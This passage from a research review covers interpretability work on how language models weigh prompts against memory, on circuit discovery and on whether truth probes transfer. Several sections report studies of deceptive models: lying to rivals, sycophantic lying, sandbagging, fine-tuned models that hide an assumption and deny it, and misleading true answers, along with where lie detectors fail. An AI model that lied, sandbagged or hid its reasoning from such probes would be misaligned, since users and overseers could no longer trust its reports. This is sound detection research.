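$h$ is the original activation and $\tilde h$ is the edited one. Subtracting $(u\cdot h)\,u$ removes the original value along $u$, and $c$ replaces it. The experiments used $c=6$ for the prompt and $c=-6$ for memory.

Minder and colleagues counted a test as correct only if the model gave the prompt's answer with the direction at one setting and the remembered answer with it at the other. The fine-tuned model scored 83% this way, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The instruct model without fine-tuning scored 73% using the same direction. The base model did well with it when the prompt included ten examples but scored 0% without them. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B.

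In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening two conflict heads had little effect. This is compatible with a single direction being effective, because many later heads could respond to the same signal.

Gupta and Gupta found a comparable direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from the difference in means between prompts the model followed and prompts it answered from memory. The direction hardly changed during training, and its cosine similarity with the directions in four trained models was 0.915 to 0.984. Subtracting it from the DPO-trained model reduced the share of answers that followed the prompt to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% for a random direction of the same length. Part of that drop came from answers that committed to neither the prompt nor memory.

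These directions indicate which source the model should use, not whether a statement is true. A model can be instructed to ignore the context even when the context is correct. To use such a direction to avoid relying on false statements, the model would have to detect that a statement is false and set the direction accordingly. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, either the instruction or the researchers set the direction.

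### When both answers come from memory

Training data can also contradict itself, leaving two incompatible answers in a model's memory. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created this situation by continuing to train four models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the data contained two versions that differed in one detail, such as the person's university. Another 1,000 people had only one version. They also trained a second copy of each model on data without the contradictions.

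Measured with the logit lens, the next-word predictions of both copies of GPT-2 XL became more certain through the middle layers. From layer 40 of 48, the predictions of the copy with contradictory training became less certain again, while the other copy's predictions kept converging on one answer. The other three models showed the same pattern in their final layers.

Pham and colleagues then looked for heads that resolve such conflicts in general. For each person, they listed the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer. They treated a head as shared if it appeared on these lists for at least half of the 1,000 people. To change an answer, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from the copy trained on only one version:

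| Model | Number of shared heads | Answers changed, shared heads | Answers changed, 30 heads chosen for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 | 4.7% | 68.1% |
| OPT-2.7B | 14 | 33.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 51.5% | 92.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27 | 46.9% | 80.5% |

The comparison is skewed for GPT-2 XL because its shared set has only five heads. In Llama and Qwen the sets are closer in size, but the shared heads were still only a little over half as effective. With real facts, the shared heads changed between 2.8% and 29.3% of answers.

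Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two facts and that the stronger signal determines the output, with no dedicated mechanism to choose between them. They note that their search was too coarse to rule out a shared circuit. The heads chosen for each person may also perform better because they carry that person's answer, not because they resolve the conflict.

### Is there one circuit to find?

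All these searches assume that a particular set of components produces a behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, challenge that assumption using a task that Dahiya and Blondin also used, in which a model must choose between "Mary" and "John". They searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could choose the right name with all other connections set to zero. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing any connection from the first set.

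The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Run on its own, each gave the right name every time. When Chen and colleagues instead removed either circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. By the usual tests, either could be taken for the circuit that does the task. The overlap is still higher than chance, since two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 connections.

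Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for the same task. However, the search itself may create some of them. Choosing which of GPT-2's more than 30,000 connections to keep is a powerful form of training, so a selected subset might do the task in isolation without having the same role in the full model.

Circuits that look different can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy sequences of tokens, using rare tokens in some searches and common ones in others. They extracted 75 circuits, which differed from one search to the next even when the tokens were equally common. But connections found with rare tokens also helped copy common ones, and a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the searches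 had found different parts of one copying mechanism.

A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms, so the opposite mistake is possible. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, scored circuits by how much of the model's normal preference for the right answer they preserve, where 1 is all and 0 is none. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on remembering which object was in which box. A single search on a mix of the two tasks found a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A researcher could not tell from those two scores that the circuit contained two mechanisms.

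Rai and colleagues then made versions of the same task, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found for each version worked about as well on the other version as the other version's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits transferred this well, and in 7 pairs neither did. The exception was copying repeated sequences, where both circuits transferred in all nine pairs.

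This makes copying a better candidate for a stable mechanism than the whole process by which a model chooses between the prompt and a remembered fact. To support the claim that a single circuit handles these conflicts, researchers would have to show that a circuit found on terse claims about sports also explains the model's answers to coherent passages about capitals, and vice versa. Li and colleagues provide part of this evidence, since the heads they chose using prompts about capitals also steer answers about sports and companies. But they selected heads with consistent effects across prompts and left out those that favour the prompt in some cases and the remembered fact in others. An explanation of the model's normal behaviour would have to include those heads too.

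## Where truth probes carry over and where they fail

The claim that language models have a general truth direction can mean that the same training method finds a truth direction in another model, that one direction works for another kind of statement, or that one direction works at another layer of the same model. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

### Reading a transfer test

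Researchers test whether a direction works for another kind of statement by training a probe on one set of statements and measuring its AUROC on another. With several sets, the scores form a matrix with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal shows how well each probe does on new statements from its own set. If a diagonal score is low, a linear probe can hardly separate true from false statements in that set even after training on it, so low scores in the rest of the column reveal little about transfer. Away from the diagonal, a score near 0.5 means the probe doesn't transfer, and a score near 0 means it usually scores false statements above true ones.

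Shared wording between training and test statements could produce a high transfer score. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this on Marks and Tegmark's statements with a classifier that used only the words. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, it classified 50% of negated Spanish translations correctly. The probes on the two larger LLaMA-2 models reached 96% and 99%, so shared wording can't explain their transfer.

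Low scores are harder to interpret. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates the problem with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, reports it truthfully to an ally and reports the opposite to a rival:

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model with rewards until it always deceived rivals about a secret bit. A probe trained only on ally trials may detect the model's answer instead of the bit, and would then get the bit wrong in every rival trial. Campbell and colleagues' lying experiment has the same ambiguity. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on the bit in rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

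The bit could therefore still be read when the score was close to 0. The better probe was trained on about twice as many examples. The bit was also given explicitly in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. The experiment shows how a transfer test can mislead, but it doesn't show how models represent facts.

A score near 0.5 can also mislead, because a direction that works for both kinds of deception may exist even when ordinary training doesn't find it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's deceptive replies in role-play scenarios and tested it on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. It scored 0.606, while a probe trained on sandbagging scored 0.869. When they restricted the role-play probe to about 14 of the 100 directions along which its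 training activations varied most, it scored about 0.83, which shows that a direction that worked for both did exist. They needed labelled sandbagging examples to choose those 14, so this isn't a way to catch an unfamiliar kind of lie.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran a large transfer test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

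- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, such as whether telling a jury the correct information is wrong

Ying and colleagues added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with the user claiming expertise and proposing an answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model abandoned its own answer for the user's. For "expectation-inverted" lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled the true statements as the lies because a user would then expect falsehoods.

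Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. This is good evidence for a truth direction shared by several kinds of statement, although Gemini 3 Pro wrote four of the five datasets, and a probe might be picking up on patterns in how it writes false sentences. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie.

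In the expectation-inverted lying set, true statements count as lies, so a probe that detected only literal truth would score close to 0. The probes scored about 0.55, so they were tracking neither literal truth nor honesty as Ying and colleagues define it. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, probably because its training labels had reversed the probe's sign.

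A model that sycophantically accepts an expert's answer may have changed its estimate of what is true, in which case it isn't lying. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, mostly when it was less confident. When Ying and colleagues kept only the questions the model had originally answered correctly, the results hardly changed. This makes it less likely that a changed estimate explains the results, but doesn't exclude it.

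### What joint training proves

A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as a probe trained on that domain alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists but that training on one domain fails to find it.

However, a single probe can work on every kind of statement even if the kinds share no truth direction. Suppose true and false statements of one kind lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those of another kind at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each kind uses its own coordinate, yet a probe along (1, 1) classifies all four points correctly. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be sums of narrower ones.

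In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question-answering and mathematics datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as one made by adding up the weights of seven separate probes. This suggests that a probe trained on several datasets may work as a sum of dataset-specific probes.

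The inverted labels also mean that the joint probe of Ying and colleagues can't succeed on every domain by detecting only whether a statement is true. It has to classify a true statement as honest after an ordinary prompt and as dishonest after the prompt about pretending.

Leaving a whole domain out of training is a harder test, because a probe that combines the directions learned from other domains may not work on a domain with a different direction. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh, and performance fell substantially each time. Probes transferred well between general-knowledge datasets, but poorly to or from biology and mathematics. These probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct, which is slightly different from whether a statement is true, because a model may have no internal sign that its mistake is false.

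Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, saw a similar drop when they trained whole Gemma-3 models, which are more flexible than linear probes, to recognise their own lies. AUROC reached 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, and more varied training data didn't help. Detectors transferred between situations that looked alike, such as denying an ability to draw with text characters and playing chess badly on purpose.

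*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that training probes on more than one dataset improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models it tested. In Qwen2-7B, for example, transfer on science questions rose by 31 points. In GPT-2 models the gain was at most 5.2 points.

### Why perpendicular probes can agree

Azizian and colleagues also measured the angles between their probes. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal, although 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports similarities between −0.15 and 0.15 for the ARC (school science questions), MMLU and TruthfulQA directions in two small models. Yet on related MMLU subjects, selecting answers with the ARC direction gave accuracy 6 to 20 percentage points higher than using the model's own probabilities.

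Nearly perpendicular directions can do the same job because activations hardly vary along most dimensions. Take two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0. If activations vary a lot along the first coordinate and very little along the second, both probes give almost the same scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by how the test activations vary, $\Sigma$:

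$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

With variances of 1 and 0.01, the two probes in the example have a similarity of (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98. Across pairs of domains, this similarity measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

The fit is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and is almost always right there, so a probe that agrees with it must also do well. The result is a good reason to distrust arguments based on the ordinary angle between probes, but it doesn't explain why some domains share a direction. The formula also can't predict whether a probe will catch a new kind of lie, because computing it requires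 a probe that already works on that kind of lie.

### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

If a single direction represented every kind of truth, erasing one kind should damage the others. Ying and colleagues tested this with LEACE, a method that changes activations just enough to stop any linear probe from predicting a chosen label. They erased one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the altered activations.

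Probes for the erased kind of truth fell to chance accuracy, but probes for the other kinds stayed almost perfect on statements of their own kind. Transfer between kinds became inconsistent, and a new probe might work on some domains and fail completely on others. The kinds of truth therefore overlap only partly.

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. They found several perpendicular directions that worked in every domain. The accuracy of the best one ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about insider trading. After removing these and other shared directions, they still found directions that worked well in one domain and hardly at all elsewhere. They describe this as a spectrum from general to specific truth directions. However, a direction that works on only one dataset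 may reflect that dataset's wording instead of a special kind of truth.

They also steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along these directions while it answered factual questions. The specific directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These shifts changed the odds by about 5% and 7%, much less than Marks and Tegmark's near-complete reversals. The general direction was also fitted to sycophancy, which may make it poorly suited to factual questions.

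### Base models and chat models

Training a model for chat seems to make it represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual, fictional, logical and definitional statements, then tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes scored 0.74 on the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 on the respective chat versions.

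Two Qwen models showed the same change only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly, so the result depends somewhat on the method. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. They didn't test that explanation, and training could increase sycophancy and move its representation without either change causing the other.

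### The same direction at another layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models, mainly the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their statements form a ladder of difficulty:

| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle layers |
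| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting among two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting among five or six | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Later layers |
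| Arithmetic | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Later layers |

A probe trained on single facts was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but on negated facts it scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and worked only from the middle layers. The early probes seem to detect whether the city and the country belong together, the association that Bürger and colleagues had separated from truth.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions explains. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general truth direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about a third. In later layers, the general direction dominated and the polarity-sensitive direction faded. The two-direction account thus describes a stage in the model's processing, and which direction looks more important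 depends partly on the layer a study chooses.

On the simpler factual tasks, probes from late layers point in similar directions to each other but in different directions from early-layer probes. This pattern is weaker for arithmetic and longer counting tasks. Angles between probes can mislead, so the reversal on negated facts is better evidence that the early and late directions have different functions.

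Armstrong and colleagues found that their method worked best at 56% to 70% of a model's depth in all five models they tested. This range is useful for choosing a layer, but it doesn't show that one direction works across layers. They started their search at about 60% depth, so they couldn't have found a much earlier peak.

### Harder statements and added instructions

A change in difficulty hurt transfer more than a change in subject. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation averaged 0.96 on the three simplest tasks about cities but did much worse on sums with two operations. A probe trained on counting how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on the same task with five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city task scored 0.82. The decline began at three cities. With two, a model can check whether both are in the country instead of counting.

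Poulis and colleagues didn't measure how well the models could judge these statements. If a model can't work out the sum or keep count while reading, it has no correct answer to represent, and a low score reflects the model's ability more than how it represents truth. The harder statements are also longer.

The prompt also affects the probes' directions and how well they transfer. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the earlier ones. Transfer from arithmetic to the simple facts improved, reaching 1.0 for one-operation sums and 0.96 for two-operation sums. An unrelated opening sentence also changed the directions but didn't improve transfer in the same way.

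When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. A likely explanation is that, after "Answer:", the probe detects the answer the model is about to give. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the end of such a prompt already contain that answer. The activations for "yes" or "no" would be much the same whether the statement was about a sum or a city.

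*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth probes perform worse when a statement's wording changes superficially, across several model families and probing methods. Von Klinski and colleagues found that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly when the same kind of content appears in a chat.

### The same method in another model

The case for applying the same method to another model is stronger. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success:

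| Model | Topics with successful transfer to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. As a control, they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones. Probe scores on statements about animals fell from perfect to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had relied on something the model learned in training.

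But Bao and colleagues probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12 or 13, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. A later layer might have given a better result, so the ranking could partly reflect how far each model's processing had progressed by the chosen layer.

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) carried truth directions from one model to another instead of finding a new direction in each. They tested six models from four families. To transfer a probe, they ran two models on the same 600 neutral sentences, calculated the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations, and applied it to one model's probe for use on the other. On TruthfulQA, the rotated difference-of-means probes scored 0.82, compared with 0.87 for probes of the same type trained on the target model.

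On sycophancy, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for these probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. Part of that loss comes from differences in the models' behavior rather than their geometry, since the probe predicts whether a model will give in to the user, and two models often respond differently to the same prompt. Early attempts to steer with rotated directions also failed, so the evidence for carrying a direction between models is limited to reading activations.

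### Lies that come from training

Most tests of lying use a prompt that tells the model to lie. Cooney compared such lies with lies that models learned through fine-tuning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, detectors caught prompted lies more reliably in more capable models.

For the trained lies, Cooney fine-tuned two Qwen models into 13 versions with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One version assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates into French. It states this assumption in its written reasoning, but then denies knowing the user's gender. Because training had also shaped that reasoning, Cooney checked that the assumption affected new tasks too.

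Cooney tested two activation probes, training them afresh on each model. One learned from factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The other read the activation at the model's answer to the question of whether it had just lied. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Probe | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Prompted lies, AUROC | Trained lies, AUROC |
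|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The factual probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply about 75% of the time, even though its balanced accuracy was close to guessing. Much of the drop in balanced accuracy therefore comes from a threshold that no longer suits the new replies. Cooney had set it so that only 1% of ordinary replies counted as lies.

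To test whether training was responsible, Cooney prompted the original models to hide the user's gender in the same way. The factual probe was again close to chance, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the lie is trained or prompted. A direction fitted to claims about the world may not work for a model's claims about what it knows. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained ones. The trained model may represent its denial differently, or may have learned to produce the denial without representing it as false at that moment.

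### Misleading statements that are true

A model can also deceive without saying anything false. If asked which industry Broadcom operates in, it could reply that Broadcom originally made LEDs. For *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote an honest answer, a lie and a misleading but literally true answer to each of 97 questions. With two examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading truth for 74 questions, Llama-3.1-8B for 67 and Mistral-7B for only 22.

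Berger then trained truth probes on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, either alone or as replies to questions in a short dialogue. The table shows how often the probes classified each kind of answer as false:

| Model | Training text | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogues | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
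| Gemma-2-9B | Statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogues | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogues | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

The figures for misleading truths are lower, which Berger treats as a limitation of using truth probes to detect deception, but they are still surprisingly high for probes that are supposed to detect falsehood. Probes trained on bare statements were also given Berger's answers without the questions. Without its question, a remark about Broadcom's early products is true and not misleading, yet these probes classified about half of such sentences as false. They may have been responding to unfamiliar facts or unusual phrasing.

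In the dialogues, a probe could also detect when a reply doesn't answer the question. That would explain why training on dialogues raised the figures for misleading truths while lowering those for honest answers. In Mistral-7B, the dialogue probe marked misleading truths as false more often than it did lies, which a probe that detected only falsehood would not do.

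## Statements that are true only in a supposed world

"Cats love cabbages" is false, but it may become true if we suppose that cats are vegetarians. When a model reads "If cats were vegetarians, cats would love cabbages", its truth signal could follow any of three things:

- **Real-world truth:** the claim about cabbages is false, because cats eat meat.
- **Truth within the text:** the claim is true, because the text supposes vegetarian cats.
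- **What the current speaker would assert:** the claim is true if the person or character whose words the model is producing would say it.

The full conditional can't tell these apart, since it is a reasonable thing to say in the real world too. A separate sentence, "Cats love cabbages", works better:

| What comes before the sentence | Real world | Text | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | False | False | False |
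| A story about vegetarian cats, with its narrator speaking | False | True | True |
| The same story, with a character speaking who lies about what cats eat | False | True | False |
| An instruction to play someone who wrongly thinks cats are vegetarians | False | False | True |

Each of the lower three rows separates one reading from the other two, so an experiment that uses only one row often leaves two readings possible.

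### What models write after an "if"

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied only models' word choices. They gave five models sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with" and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish". The table shows how often two of the models preferred the vegetarian option, across 10,720 generated items:

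| Context | GPT-2 small | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 14.7% |
| "Because cats are carnivores" | 29.5% | 2.5% |
| "If cats were vegetarians" | 53.7% | 71.3% |
| "If cats were vegetarians", then "In reality" | 51.9% | 28.0% |

After "In reality", the right answer is "fish" again. GPT-2 small's preference hardly changed, so the model was probably responding to the association between "vegetarians" and "cabbages". The preferences of the three other models, all from the BERT family, changed by less than 9 points. GPT-3 responded to "In reality", but on the smaller set of hand-written items its preference fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

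In another test, "pets" replaced "cats", so the model had no stored fact to rely on. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies they aren't, while "Because the pets are vegetarians" means they are. GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 47.6% of items after the "if" clause and 32.2% after the "because" clause, compared with 73.8% without either clause. The word "vegetarians" therefore affected its choice more than the difference between "if" and "because" did.

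These models are old, but the same problem affects work on activations. If a probe's score for "Cats love cabbages" rises after a supposition containing the word "vegetarians", that word alone may explain the rise.

### When one statement depends on another

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how a truth probe's reading of one statement depends on the statements before it. In one prompt, they ask when New York has its shortest period of daylight, call the statement "December is during the winter for New York" correct, and end by calling one of the possible answers correct. In another version, they call the statement about winter incorrect.

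A model that relied on its own knowledge would ignore this label, because it knows when winter is. A model that followed the text would stop treating the statement as support for "December". Schouten and colleagues turned these two expectations into error scores. Here $p$ is the probability that the probe gives the answer, with the premise affirmed, with it denied, or with no premise at all:

$$E_3=\max\left(\frac{p_{\text{denied}}-p_{\text{alone}}}{p_{\text{affirmed}}-p_{\text{alone}}},\,0\right)\qquad E_4=\left|\frac{p_{\text{affirmed}}-p_{\text{denied}}}{p_{\text{affirmed}}-p_{\text{alone}}}\right|$$

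Suppose an answer scores 0.5 alone, 0.8 after the affirmed premise and 0.6 after the denied one. Then $E_3$ is 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33, and $E_4$ is 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67. A signal that follows the text has an $E_3$ of 0, and one that follows the model's own estimate of whether the premise is true has an $E_4$ of 0.

They also used descriptions of pictures that the model could not see. For example, the prompt calls the description "Four children are playing in some water" correct or incorrect, and then says that the children are wet. These are the average probabilities from difference-of-means probes on Llama-2-7B, which they had trained without any premises:

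| Material | Label on the premise | Supported statements | Contradicted statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Correct | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Science questions | Incorrect | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Pictures | Correct | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Pictures | Incorrect | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

On the science questions, denying the premises removed most of the gap, which supports the text reading. $E_3$ averaged 0.20 and $E_4$ averaged 1.28. Copying the word "correct" from the premise can't explain the gap, because it would raise supported and contradicted answers alike.

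The label made no difference for the pictures, although the model could learn about them only from the text. The probe may have responded to the link between "water" and "wet" regardless of what the text asserted. The correct labels for some of these statements can also be guessed from their wording alone. One probe that showed no sensitivity to the premises still classified 63% of the statements correctly.

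Irrelevant text also shifted the scores. On the science questions, an unrelated premise shifted them about 0.8 times as much as the relevant one did, and a string of random characters about 0.7 times as much. Training the probes on examples with premises reduced both effects but didn't remove them. In OLMo-7B, the later layers of the instruction-tuned version followed the labels more closely than those of the base version.

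Schouten and colleagues then moved Llama-2-13B's activations for an affirmed premise towards "false" along the truth direction and measured the probe's score for the statement that followed. The score fell by up to about 10 percentage points for statements the premise supported and rose for statements it contradicted. This effect is more specific than the general loss of confidence that Ravfogel and colleagues found after false sentences. It suggests that the model uses the premise's position on the truth direction to compute the position of what follows from it. But the experiment used the same direction for both the intervention and the measurement, so it doesn't show that the model's answers would change. The prompts also assert or deny their premises rather than introducing them with "if".

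### Speaking as Darwin

A false assumption can also come from the role a model is asked to play. A model answering as Charles Darwin in 1882 may say that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared such "era-believed" claims with "era-false" claims, which cover similar topics but which Darwin would also have rejected, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* Both kinds of claim are false, so a signal for real-world truth should treat them alike, while a signal for what the speaker would assert should rate only the era-believed claims as true.

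One study tested ten historical figures and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. When a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to play one of these characters, probe scores relative to their starting values were higher for claims believed in the character's era than for claims considered false at the time. This held for all 15 characters, but the scores for the two kinds of claim stayed close together.

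Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the average false statement was at 0 and the average true one at 1. After they fine-tuned Llama on 300 answers in character, era-believed claims averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that were true both then and now. Fine-tuning had raised the average for era-believed claims by only 0.05, so most of its distance from 0 did not come from the role. When the user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model also stood by its era-believed claims much less often than the true ones (14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9%).

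These results mostly support the real-world reading, with a slight pull towards the speaker. Other kinds of training had larger effects:

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | False claims tested | Rise in score | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | Era-believed | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training on a character's worldview | Era-believed | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that made the model broadly misaligned | Mainly denial of atrocities and praise for their perpetrators | 0.28 | 56% |

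(The 56% in the bottom row covers a wider range of false claims.)

A separate probe distinguished, with 95.2% accuracy, claims believed in a character's era from claims that were false by that era's standards. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the model may represent what a character would endorse separately from what is true. But the probe could instead have learned to tell obsolete science from invented claims.

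Sturgeon and colleagues placed the claims in the user's turn, where the character isn't the one speaking, but scoring them in the model's own turn gave similar results. In control experiments, they gave the model 32 biographical questions and answers, either about one character or drawn from a mix of the other characters. In Llama, the advantage of era-believed claims was 0.88 with the right biography and still 0.67 with the mixed ones. These results are hard to interpret because the readings came from layer 30, where the probe could not tell true from false statements in chat format. In Qwen 3 8B, where the probe did work in that format, the advantage was 1.18 with the right biography and −0.27 with the mixed ones, so the character itself seems to matter in that model.

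### Conversations that reverse the signal

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger shifts in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers trained a probe on the model's "Yes" and "No" answers to basic factual questions. Before each question, they then added a short exchange in which a user declares it "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. The probe then rated false answers as more factual than true ones. The same thing happened in Qwen3 14B.

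Like Jayabahu's ally-trained probe, this one may have learned which answer fits the situation. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to its training, so that it had to identify the factual answer in both settings. Then they replayed a scripted conversation in which the model praises the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but its readings reversed on questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%.

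In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The readings reversed as the model played each part in turn, which is the clearest support for the speaker interpretation. But people don't agree on whether machines are conscious, so the chakra result is safer evidence of a reversal. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

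A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely affected the measurements. This isn't evidence against the text reading, because the user asked the questions after the story had ended, when all three readings predict that "Nobody lives inside the sun" is true. Questions about what was true in the story would have been more informative.

Lampinen and colleagues measured the signal after the model's answer, where they could not easily test whether it affects that answer. In a separate experiment, they steered the model just before it answered. A direction that made "Yes" more likely in an empty prompt made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation, but this reversal did not occur after the conversation about consciousness.

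### Probes that follow the role

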